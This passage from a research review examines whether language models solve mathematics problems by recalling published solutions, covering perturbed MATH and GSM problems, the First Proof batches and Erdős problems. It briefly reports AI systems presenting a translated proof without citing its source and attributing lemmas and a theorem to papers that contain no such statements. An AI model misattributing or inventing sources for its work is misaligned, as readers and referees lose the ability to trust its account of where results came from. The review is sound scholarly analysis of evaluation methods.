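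Later models lost much less. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic in original and modified form. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the modified versions. It solved the original but failed the modified version of 1.8% of the problems, so it must have done the reverse on about 0.5%. Recall of answers can explain little of Haiku's success on these problems. The results don't show whether it recalled methods, and GSM8K problems are poorly suited to testing this because they rarely allow several practical routes.

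Accuracy drops somewhat more on altered competition problems. Hong, Wu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, wrote programs that generated five new versions of each of 115 MATH problems. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 97.4% of the originals and 92.5% of the new versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% to 92.5%, and the small Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 87.8% to 72.7%. For seven of the problems, o3-mini solved the original but at most one of the five new versions, as we would expect if it had memorized those seven answers.

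However, random numbers can make the arithmetic messier. One original problem has a right triangle with legs of 10 and 24, so the hypotenuse is exactly 26 and the answer is $\frac{5}{13}$. In one new version, the legs are 16 and 10, the hypotenuse is $\sqrt{356}$, and the model has to give the answer as 0.85. Hong and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of the new versions by hand and found no significant increase in calculation errors.

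They also rewrote programming exercises from the website LeetCode as mathematics questions, which they thought models were unlikely to have seen in that form. Changing the numbers in these questions lowered o3-mini's score by 5.0 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 7.8, about as much as on MATH (4.9 and 7.5). Perhaps the models had memorized the exercises despite the rewriting. If not, the new numbers made the questions slightly harder, and some of the drop on MATH probably has the same cause.

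### Changing the method

The canonical route still works on all these variants. Huang and colleagues studied what happens when it doesn't. They recruited twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds to modify problems from the hardest level of MATH. For each problem, an annotator wrote one variant that the original method still solved and another that it did not. Both had to stay as close as possible to the original wording and have a different answer from the original.

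Annotators made the hard variants through changes such as raising the degree of a polynomial, enlarging a number until listing every case became impractical, or removing a symmetry that the original solution had used. They double-checked their own work, and a second annotator checked each answer. The researchers then reviewed every problem where o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, disagreed with the answer key. This left 279 problems, each with one simple and one hard variant.

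The variants stayed close to the originals. When Huang and colleagues used an embedding model to search the 279 originals for the one most similar to each variant, its own original almost always ranked first, even for hard variants. For a model that had memorized the original, a variant would therefore contain many cues to the published solution.

The 18 models tested were not allowed to run code, because a short brute-force program could solve many of the problems. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models.

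| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models scored lower on the hard variants than on the original problems, by 5 to 32 points. Most scored only slightly lower on the simple variants. For o1-mini, the small loss on simple variants rules out recalled answers as the main explanation of its high score. Its 16-point drop on the hard variants could be due either to reliance on recalled methods or to the greater difficulty of those problems.

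#### Problems meant for training

MATH has a training set, which developers may use to train models, and a test set, which they are supposed to leave out. Huang and colleagues took 164 problems from the training set and 115 from the test set, which allows a rough check on the effect of familiarity. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32% of the original training problems but 5% of the original test problems. On the simple variants, it solved 7% of those based on training problems and 8% of those based on test problems. Its advantage on the training problems vanished when the numbers in them changed, although the same methods still worked, so it had apparently learned those particular problems without learning methods it could reuse.

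Llama 3.1 8B solved 45% of the training originals and 24% of the test originals. The gap shrank to 9 points on the simple variants, a difference that could be chance with so few problems, and to 2 points on the hard ones. o1-mini had no such gap on the originals. This doesn't rule out recall, because the test problems have also been public for years, and Qwen models could reproduce many of them from partial text.

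#### What the errors looked like

In one of the originals, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats is $\frac{10}{120} = \frac{1}{12}$. In the hard variant, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is $\frac{1}{36}$.

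Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solution correctly included the condition that all three people must sit together, but it did not account for the order and gave the answer $\frac{1}{12}$. The model solved the problem in ten of 20 repeated trials, and three of its ten wrong answers had this kind of error.

In another problem, o1-mini had to find the smallest integer $n$ for which $\lfloor n^2/9 \rfloor - \lfloor n/3 \rfloor^2 = 2$, where $\lfloor x \rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down. The original problem used 4 and 2 in place of 9 and 3 and asked for all such integers. In five of 20 trials, o1-mini gave both 10 and 13 instead of only the smaller. Huang and colleagues count this as remembering what the original asked for. But o1-mini solved the equation correctly, and a model that tends to list every solution could make the same mistake without having seen the original.

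In both examples, the central idea of the original solution arguably still works. The published solution to the seating problem picks the middle person first, and a solver can still start that way, then place the two neighbours in order. The published solution to the equation treats even and odd $n$ separately, and the variant only requires sorting $n$ by its remainder after division by 3 instead of 2. These mistakes are better evidence that models miss a changed condition than that the original route no longer works.

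Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorization. If the 40% rate held for all 56 problems on which o1-mini failed the hard variant after solving an easier version, memorization would account for about 22 failures, or half of the 44-problem drop. But with a sample of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The inspectors also judged memorization from the solutions, without knowing what the models had trained on.

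Few errors came from repeating the original answer. On the hard variants, o1-mini gave the original problem's answer in 9 of its 60 errors, and such repeats made up less than 10% of errors for 15 of the 18 models. The researchers found only one case, from a small Gemma model, in which a response repeated the text of the model's response to the original problem. A model can still follow a remembered route without repeating the answer or the text, since the same route will usually give a new wrong answer when the numbers have changed.

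#### Showing the model the original solution

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt before asking for a solution to a variant. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 58% to 83% on the simple variants and from 39% to 49% on the hard ones. With a random problem and solution from the same subject in the prompt instead, accuracy on the hard variants was 41%. So the original solutions were useful even for problems that they supposedly could not solve.

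Giving o1-mini the original solution as an example made no overall difference on the hard variants, as 24 wrong answers became right and 24 right answers became wrong. Huang and colleagues interpret the new mistakes as cases where the example misled the model. But some answers would have changed anyway, because o1-mini sometimes solved a problem in one run and failed it in another. Running it twice under the same conditions should produce roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction. Estimating how many of the 24 new mistakes the example caused would require comparing them with the changes between two runs without it.

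### Newer models

These results are for models from 2024. No MATH-Perturb scores seem to be public for models released in 2026, and the original problems have become too easy to rank the best models. On Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a now-archived leaderboard for 500 MATH problems, Gemini 3 Pro led with 96.4%, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 were within half a point.

The closest recent results concern how a problem is presented. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 after 13 kinds of change, including distorted syntax and unusual visual layouts. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some models refused or failed to answer some of the problems, so a drop does not necessarily mean that the reasoning failed. The canonical routes still work on these versions, and a model that had memorized one could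 use it once it had deciphered the problem. The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini suggest that these models don't depend on the exact presentation, but don't show what either would do if the canonical route failed.

### Is a hard variant just harder?

A model can do worse on hard variants simply because they require more work. The seven-cube tower needs six cases instead of three, and Huang and colleagues asked their annotators for variants that called for more advanced skills.

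Results on engineering problems show how large a drop difficulty alone might cause. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) reports results on 52 standard problems and 25 harder ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of eleven models that solved at least 45 of the standard problems, but it solved only 13 of the harder ones. Nothing indicates that the harder problems were disguised versions of the standard ones, so the drop need not involve memory of any particular solution. Seven other models solved at least 22 of the harder problems, so the size of the drop can vary widely between models.

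One remedy is to edit the problem so that it becomes easier but the published route no longer works. If the towers have two cubes, for example, the child can choose any of three colours for each position, so there are nine towers. The bijection still gives 1260. Difficulty could not explain why a model answered 1260 here, but that number is so implausible that few capable models would give it.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to 80 puzzles. In the classic rabbit puzzle, a breeding pair multiplies according to the Fibonacci sequence. The paper's version makes the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model concluded that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile and produced the Fibonacci sequence, whereas a model without extended reasoning gave the simple answer. Since the altered puzzle is trivial,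 something about the familiar one must have caused the reasoning model's error.

Even so, the model may have been trying to guess what the user meant. Jang and colleagues also found a case where a model was told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi and dismissed the statement as a typo. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) examines this possibility too, using elementary problems with subtly changed conditions. The best models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, often lost more than 60% of their performance on the changed problems. Telling the models that the problem was correct as written helped somewhat, but most of the loss remained, and it tended to make them worse on the original problems.

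When the variant can't be made easier, researchers need to measure how much harder it is. They could ask people who have never seen the original to solve both versions, or make the same edit to a matched problem that the models can't have memorized. Suppose the same kind of edit lowers accuracy from 95% to 78% on a well-known problem set and from 95% to 82% on an unfamiliar one. The edit would explain 13 points of the first drop, and familiarity would explain at most the other 4.

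Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, tested models on public and unpublished multiple-choice questions. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which became the new correct option, so a model could no longer succeed by recognizing a remembered answer. On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU, a public test, and 50% on university entrance questions that had never been public. Most of the loss therefore occurred even on questions the models could not have memorized. The extra 7 points on MMLU may reflect contamination, but the two tests also differ in subject and level.

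### Habit without a remembered solution

Those results also show that a strong learned bias can look like memorization. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the correct option on only 9% of the altered English MMLU questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in training that "None of the others" is usually wrong. If so, a model would avoid that option even on questions it had never seen.

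Similarly, a model that puts both spare cubes on top may have memorized the tower problem, or it may have learned from many counting problems that adding back what is missing often works. Both explanations predict 1260. Doctors and psychologists use the term Einstellung effect for the tendency to apply a familiar approach where it no longer fits. *MedEinst* (2026) tests for it with medical cases that look like one diagnosis but contain subtle evidence for another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the more accurate models on the ordinary cases, but on these it gave the misleading diagnosis 60.9% of the time. It could have learned to associate the symptoms with that diagnosis from thousands of patients' cases without remembering any one of them.

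People make such mistakes too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios and changed a word or two between versions. If soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets warmer, and both people and models said so. If the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, the soup should get colder, but both often got this wrong. Across question categories, people's accuracy closely tracked the accuracy of the model most similar to them. The participants presumably had not memorized a published answer about soup on a stove. They were responding to a familiar pattern, and the models may have been too.

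This weakens the inference from shared mistakes on hard variants. If many solvers who had never seen the original would also put both cubes on top, then two models that both answer 1260 for the seven-cube tower need not have got that answer from a shared source. A researcher could estimate how common the mistake is without the original by giving the seven-cube problem to people who have not seen it, or by giving the models an unfamiliar counting problem that invites the same mistake. If the models made the mistake equally often on both problems, habit would be a simpler explanation than memorization.

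### Coding the routes

All of these studies rely mainly on accuracy, which can't show whether a model that gets a hard variant right first tried the published route, or whether two models that get it wrong made the same mistake. Jang and colleagues come closest to tracking the route itself. In addition to the puzzles, they altered 84 problems from AIME and MATH. They divided each model's reasoning into paragraphs $r_1, \dots, r_p$, turned each paragraph into a vector, and compared it with the solution to the original problem, $r_{\text{orig}}$, and the solution to the altered one, $r_{\text{mod}}$. Their score is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution:

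$$S = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbb{1}\left[\cos(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \cos(r_i, r_{\text{mod}})\right].$$

They call this the "contamination ratio", although it concerns the model's reasoning, not whether the problem was in its training data. Accuracy hardly changed while the ratio was below about 40%, but fell sharply above that. In wrong solutions, the ratio rose as the reasoning went on.

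The accuracy figures cover only attempts in which the model had understood the altered conditions, as judged by another model from the first 15 paragraphs of the attempt. This helps separate misreading a problem from misapplying a method. On the altered AIME problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 49% and the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B scored 59%, but the margins of error were large enough that the difference could be chance.

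The ratio is a rough guide to routes. It uses the same kind of vector comparison that Lee and colleagues found to conflate wording with approach. On the seven-cube problem, a model that considered the bijection would also get a higher ratio, even if it then spotted the double count and switched to casework. That may be why low ratios did so little harm to accuracy. Jang and colleagues calculated the ratio only for altered problems, so it doesn't show how often the models took the published route when that route worked.

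No published study appears to have coded the routes that models take on the original, simple and hard versions of the same problems. Lee and colleagues' method of grouping solutions by approach would make such a study feasible. Several models would solve each version many times. Coders who didn't know which model had written each solution would record the final route and any routes the model had tried and abandoned. They would need the model's full reasoning, which some developers don't release.

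Such a study would also need a baseline for how much results vary when nothing meaningful changes. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) measures this variation in correctness, using 677 pairs of GSM8K problems that differ only in the characters' names or in how the numbers are written, such as "60%" and "60 percent". A pair counts as a flip if the model solves the original but not the edited version. The same comparison for routes would show how often a model switches between the bijection and casework when the child's cubes only change from green to yellow. Switches on a hard variant would be informative only if they were more frequent than that.

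Finally, the study would include unfamiliar problems with the same choice of routes and the same edits. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a structural engineering test, shows how many problems this might take. It compares 13 models on 98 textbook problems and 102 original ones, and the median model did only 1.8 points better on the textbook problems. But with about 100 problems in each group, a model that was equally good at both could show a gap of several points by chance, and the largest gap for any model was 9 points. If models used the bijection in 90% of runs on the tower problem but in 50% on well-matched unfamiliar problems, familiarity would plausibly explain the difference. If they also kept trying the bijection first on the seven-cube tower, but not on the unfamiliar problem with the same trap, their agreement would be hard to explain without recall.

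## New problems with no published solution

A *fresh problem* is a newly written problem whose solution was not public when the model was trained or tested. A model can't recall that solution, but it can adapt one it recalls from a similar problem or apply a technique it learned from many others. A model with web access can also look for a similar solution while it works.

Fresh problems that resemble published ones can mislead a researcher. In Case A above, the two models' agreement fell from 0.52 to 0.25 when recall became impossible. Suppose a researcher tests them on fresh problems, half of which closely resemble published ones, and the models adapt a published route as often as they would have recalled it. Agreement then averages about 0.39. Models that recalled half as often and mostly reasoned their way to the canonical route would also average about 0.39 on fresh problems that didn't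 resemble any published ones. To tell these two explanations apart, the researcher has to know how close the nearest published proof is to each problem.

### First Proof

The First Proof project tests AI systems on questions that research mathematicians have answered but not yet published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) shared the first batch, ten questions from their own research, in *First Proof*. They encrypted the answers and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Public models such as GPT-5.2 Pro wrote confident proofs for all ten, and two were correct. OpenAI tried an unreleased model and said that five of its proofs, later six, were probably correct. However, mathematicians worked alongside the model, so they may have influenced some of the routes. The organisers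 did not enforce rules or grade the submissions.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran their second batch of problems, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, as a formal benchmark. They asked mathematicians in many fields for problems with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. Contributors could not discuss their problem with an AI system, except in a controlled test that gave several models 30 minutes per problem through a service that retained no data. The organisers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. None of these models solved any of the final ten problems.

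The organisers then ran four systems themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The other three, ProofCouncil (from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University), Moonshot (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton), were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work. Two or three of the thirty expert referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and the editors combined their reports into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject.

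If the top two verdicts count as a pass, ProofCouncil passed on six problems, Moonshot and ChatGPT on five each, and Momus on one. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors.

### A proof translated from a published one

Abouzaid and colleagues observe that the systems tended to do best on problems structurally similar to published results. Their main example is Problem 2, by Richard Schwartz. Schwartz had recently published a proof about Möbius bands made by giving a paper strip of width 1 a half twist and joining its ends. He showed that the strip must be longer than $\sqrt{3}$ if the band is smooth and doesn't pass through itself, which settled a conjecture from 1977. Problem 2 replaces the smooth paper with a surface made of flat triangles, whose edges along the rim shrink while the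 other edges stretch. The task is to prove that the limit is still $\sqrt{3}$.

Schwartz chose this version so that a system could not just cite his theorem. It would have to find its own proof, or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate the argument to a different kind of map. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could do this fairly quickly, but someone who didn't know it might need years.

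ProofCouncil, Moonshot and ChatGPT all passed, and all translated his proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed the paper line by line in places, using its terms ("T-patterns", "bends") and its labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Moonshot used the same four labels and also left the paper out of its bibliography. ChatGPT cited the paper, but only as background for the other half of the proof. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution immediately if a human had submitted it.

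These details provide evidence that a shared route alone can't. A solver working alone might well look for two segments that end up perpendicular, since the geometry may favour that idea, but would be much less likely to choose the same four letters and the same sentences. Some of the letters could be natural abbreviations (T and B for top and bottom, say), but that would hardly explain the matching phrasing.

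The copying shows that the systems used Schwartz's paper, but not whether they learned it in training or downloaded it during a run, because the test machines could fetch papers. The organisers published the systems' logs, so a reader could check which papers each system fetched.

The broader claim, that systems do best near published results, is harder to assess from ten problems. Problem 10 asked for a von Neumann algebra analogue of a published argument about groups, and no system passed. All four systems passed Problem 7, which concerns an object its contributor had newly defined, but that problem was also easy, since its contributor and his co-authors had settled it in a few hours. Problem 6 had little related literature and had taken its two contributors four to five months, yet Moonshot and ChatGPT solved it essentially flawlessly. Being close to a published proof probably helped on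 some problems, but the problems also differed in difficulty, and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

### Did the systems take the same route?

The referees compared the solutions with each other and with the contributors' proofs, but they did not systematically classify the solutions by route. The table therefore includes only the comparisons they happened to make, and it covers the seven problems on which at least one system passed.

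| Problem | Systems that passed | Compared with each other | Compared with the contributors' proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, computability | ProofCouncil, Moonshot, ChatGPT | Moonshot and ChatGPT similar | ProofCouncil's ideas very similar |
| 2, geometry | ProofCouncil, Moonshot, ChatGPT | Same for the lower bound. ProofCouncil differed in the construction | All followed Schwartz's earlier published proof |
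| 3, probability | ProofCouncil | Only one passed | Different |
| 5, stochastic equations | ProofCouncil | Only one passed | Different |
| 6, lattices | Moonshot, ChatGPT | No comparison reported | ChatGPT's general strategy the same |
| 7, topology | All four | All gave counterexamples, with minor variations | Also a counterexample |
| 9, combinatorics | ProofCouncil, Moonshot, ChatGPT | All different | All different |

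The main weakness of this as evidence of convergence is that ProofCouncil, Moonshot and ChatGPT all ran mainly on the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro, so their agreement is closer to agreement between runs of one model than between different models. Momus ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only Problem 7 has accepted solutions from different developers' models. The question was whether a certain kind of space is always contractible. It isn't, and the obvious way to show this is to give a counterexample, so agreement was almost inevitable.

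Each system also made only one attempt per problem, so we can't tell whether Moonshot and ChatGPT gave similar solutions to Problem 1 by chance or because GPT-5.5 Pro nearly always takes that route. The three different solutions to Problem 9 also don't show that GPT-5.5 Pro has no usual route there. Problem 9 is to find a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, meaning a set of objects that the coefficients count, and many sets can have the same size. The three systems counted different objects, so their solutions may look more different than the underlying ideas were.

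#### Matching a proof that nobody had published

The cases where a system matched the contributors' unpublished proof are more informative, because the system could not have recalled that proof. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, who contributed Problem 6, described their argument as rather novel and very different from that of the closest related paper. ChatGPT nevertheless followed their general strategy. One referee described its version as the human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

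ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 also used ideas very similar to those in the contributors' unpublished proof. The contributors had built their example from the additive group of rational numbers and avoided the standard methods for such constructions. Moonshot and ChatGPT instead gave solutions that the referees found close to published work by the logician Dan Turetsky, whom neither system cited.

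These matches show that a system can arrive at the same route as a human without having seen the human solution, so at least some route agreement on published problems could also have arisen without memorization. They don't show how much of it did. "Very similar" and "same general strategy" are loose descriptions. No other mathematicians solved the problems independently, so we don't know whether most experts would have taken the same routes.

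#### Different routes and shared mistakes

Problem 5 was to prove that a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. The contributors thought one term in the equation was too irregular for classical methods, so they used newer asymptotic methods. ProofCouncil used a recent tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, to control the irregular term, and then applied a classical argument. Its intermediate result was stronger than the contributors', and all three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. The contributors had also used estimates based on stochastic sewing, though in a different way. ProofCouncil's solution was the most original in the batch, but it still combined known techniques.

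Problem 3 gives the clearest picture of how systems fail together. Non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is kept independently with probability $p$. For which $p$ is the chance that the kept weights total at least $p$ itself at least $p$? With three equal weights and $p = 0.4$, at least two must be kept, which happens with probability

$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352,$$

so the inequality fails. The contributors' main idea was to connect the problem with a conjecture about sums of numbers, the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, for which partial results let them prove the inequality for very small $p$.

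No system made that connection. ProofCouncil found a criterion that amounts to a case of the conjecture, but did not identify it as one, and used it to prove the inequality for some values that appear to be new. Momus repeated a published coupling argument without citing it. Moonshot and ChatGPT both failed because they relied on what look like the same two lemmas, one comparing weighted sums with simple averages and the other bounding a binomial probability. Both said the lemmas came from the literature, but the referees could not find them in the cited sources and constructed a counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas.

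Two systems that share such an unusual mistake almost certainly share a source. The most likely source here is GPT-5.5 Pro itself rather than a published page, since the cited pages don't contain the lemmas. A citation is therefore poor evidence of where a route came from. On Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem practically equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper that contains no such statement. The lack of a citation doesn't suggest that a route is new either, since the referees noted missing references in at least 15 of the 39 submissions.

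### The third batch

First Proof published a third batch of problems on 14 October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that at least one system solved each of the ten problems, ignoring faults in citation and exposition. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and the table counts a score of 0.5 or more as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reproduces these scores. The information on base models comes from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

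| System | Base models | Web search | Correct (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and its Pro version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1) | On | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | On | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | On | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | Off | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | Off | 0 |

The three most successful systems all used GPT-6 Astra and were the only three with web search. Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined to submit solutions to five of the ten problems and solved three of the others. Accepted solutions from Siege and the Astra-based systems can therefore be compared on three problems at most. The human and AI solutions are public, so anyone could make that comparison.

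Citations improved but remained inconsistent. Referees judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The success rates are a poor measure of progress on problems of equal difficulty, because the third batch allowed human proofs of up to twelve pages instead of eight and was scored differently. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches for that reason.

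### Open problems and machine-checked proofs

No one knows a solution to an open problem, including the person who sets it. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the help of a language model. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) cites a social-media post from the day of Alpöge's announcement reporting that an internal OpenAI model had independently found essentially the same counterexample.

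If that report is right, models from two companies converged without a published counterexample to recall. But the post is the only evidence of independence that Boldt cites. A shared counterexample also doesn't establish a shared route, and Alpöge's announcement didn't explain how the model had reached its answer. There may be few counterexamples short enough to find, so quite different searches could end at the same one.

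Some benchmarks now use open problems systematically. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics and compares how different systems approach each one. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, from September 2026, states open conjectures formally so that a computer can check the proofs. Epoch warns that solving an open problem doesn't necessarily take new ideas. Few people may have tried it, or an old paper may already contain the solution.

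A machine check can't show where a route came from. A proof assistant such as Lean checks that each step of a finished proof follows from the definitions and earlier results. If one model copied the bijection for the tower problem and another worked it out, they could submit identical formal proofs, and Lean would accept both.

Porto tried to automate the missing check for novelty. His program translates a paper's theorems into Lean and searches for earlier versions in Lean's main library and in two indexes covering millions of published statements. It also tests whether Lean's automatic tactics can prove a theorem unaided, which would make the theorem trivial.

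Another component measures how much two proofs differ in the earlier results they use, with the same formula that Lee and colleagues applied to pairs of adjacent words. The program first discards basic technical lemmas that almost every proof uses. A similar filter would help in the Euclid study, where Opus cited so many axioms that its proofs looked more different from Heath's than they were.

Porto tested the program on papers that their authors had withdrawn because the results were already known, and learned more about the obstacles than about its accuracy. A Lean translation can compile without matching the original theorem, and the earlier results often predated online preprints, so the indexes didn't contain them. Failing to find a match is therefore weak evidence that a result is new. Only the theorems were translated, so the experiments never used the comparison of proofs, the part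 most relevant to routes. A search for similar theorems might well miss a case like Problem 2, where the theorem was new but the proof closely followed an old one.

Comparing informal proofs directly may be more practical. *ProofDiff* (2026) describes a tool that compares AI-generated proofs by their arguments. Its examples include two different proofs of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and a detailed proof of the mean value theorem and a shortened revision of it. A useful tool would have to distinguish the two Cauchy–Schwarz proofs and recognise what the two versions of the mean value theorem proof share.

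### How long a problem stays fresh

A problem stops being fresh once its solution is public. First Proof published the second batch's solutions and referee reports on 10 June 2026. When *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused those solutions to test automatic graders with web search, the researchers had to block GitHub and the First Proof website and audit the sites the models visited. Blocking websites doesn't help with a model trained after publication, because the solutions may be in its training data.

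The description of a new problem can still reveal the route to its solution. First Proof's reports print each problem next to its contributors' outline of their proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a later run on the third batch that omitted these outlines from the input so that the system would not see the intended answer.

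Contests regularly produce new problems, and many contestants solve them before any solution is posted. Their written solutions could provide the human baseline that First Proof lacks, since the contestants can't have read a solution either. Researchers would have to collect the models' solutions in that same short period and classify both sets by route. Official marks can't replace this classification, because the graders who gave Moshkov and colleagues' system 30 points at the 2026 olympiad were assessing whether its proofs were correct, not how many contestants had used the same ideas.

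New problems may also be harder or easier than published ones, so they need the same difficulty checks as altered problems. First Proof adds another bias, because its organisers looked for problems that standard approaches could not solve. Models might take the same route more often on ordinary new problems, where a familiar technique works.

Models with web search need separate treatment because two of them can agree by finding the same paper during a test, even if neither memorised it. Running each model several times with search on and several times with it off would show how much of the agreement depends on search. Agreement with search off could still come from a similar solution learned in training, so researchers would also need to record the closest published proof for each problem.

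## Open Erdős problems whose earlier solutions were found afterwards

Some problems look unsolved because their published solutions have been forgotten. Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems in his papers, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the site's "open" label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of the open problems. Another, Problem 707, had a counterexample in a paper Marshall Hall published in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

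Sometimes a model solves an Erdős problem that its users believe is open, and someone later finds an older solution. Comparing the two solutions helps test whether the model recalled the old one. It probably did not if the routes differ, but if they match, the model may have either recalled the old solution or found the same route on its own.

### Thirteen answers from 700 problems

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 Erdős problems then marked as open. Aletheia's verifier passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade and 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them answered a version of the problem that Erdős evidently had not intended, often a trivial one. The researchers sorted the remaining 13 into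 four categories.

| Category | Problems | Earlier solution |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | 652, 1051 | None found |
| Partial AI solution | 654, 935, 1040 | None found for the part that Aletheia solved |
| Independent rediscovery | 397, 659, 1089 | Found by people after Aletheia had produced its own solution |
| Literature identification | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | Found by Aletheia |

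The first two categories contain the five solutions that seemed to be new. The researchers had earlier counted nine, but the number fell as they and outside experts worked through the literature, which took them longer than checking the mathematics. The researchers call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty", and the count of five may since have fallen. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* later described the project as solving four problems and finding old solutions to nine.

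A new result can also follow a known route. Kevin Barreto, one of Feng's co-authors, had helped solve Problems 205, 401, 728 and 729 with GPT-5.2 Pro, and he stresses that the arguments stay close to earlier human ones. The solution to Problem 205 resembles a heuristic argument that a user had posted in that problem's discussion on Bloom's site. A problem's page may therefore already contain the main idea of a solution while still listing the problem as open.

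### Four problems with earlier solutions

#### Problem 397

Problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients $C_m = \binom{2m}{m}$, which begin 2, 6, 20, 70. It asks whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of these coefficients equal without using any coefficient twice. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many, because for every $k \ge 3$

$$C_k \, C_{2k-2} \, C_{8k^2-8k+2} = C_{k-1} \, C_{2k} \, C_{8k^2-8k+1}.$$

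For $k = 3$ this is $C_3 C_4 C_{50} = C_2 C_6 C_{49}$. The first two coefficients on the left multiply to 1,400 and the first two on the right to 5,544, so the equation holds if $C_{50}$ is 3.96 times $C_{49}$. This is true because $C_x / C_{x-1} = 2(2x-1)/x$, which equals $198/50 = 3.96$ when $x = 50$.

Before Google published this solution, users had found the same counterexample by combining GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, a proof system from the company Harmonic. Someone later noticed that the problem is essentially identical to one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The test problem, which one forum user had called "too easy", was on the Art of Problem Solving forum.

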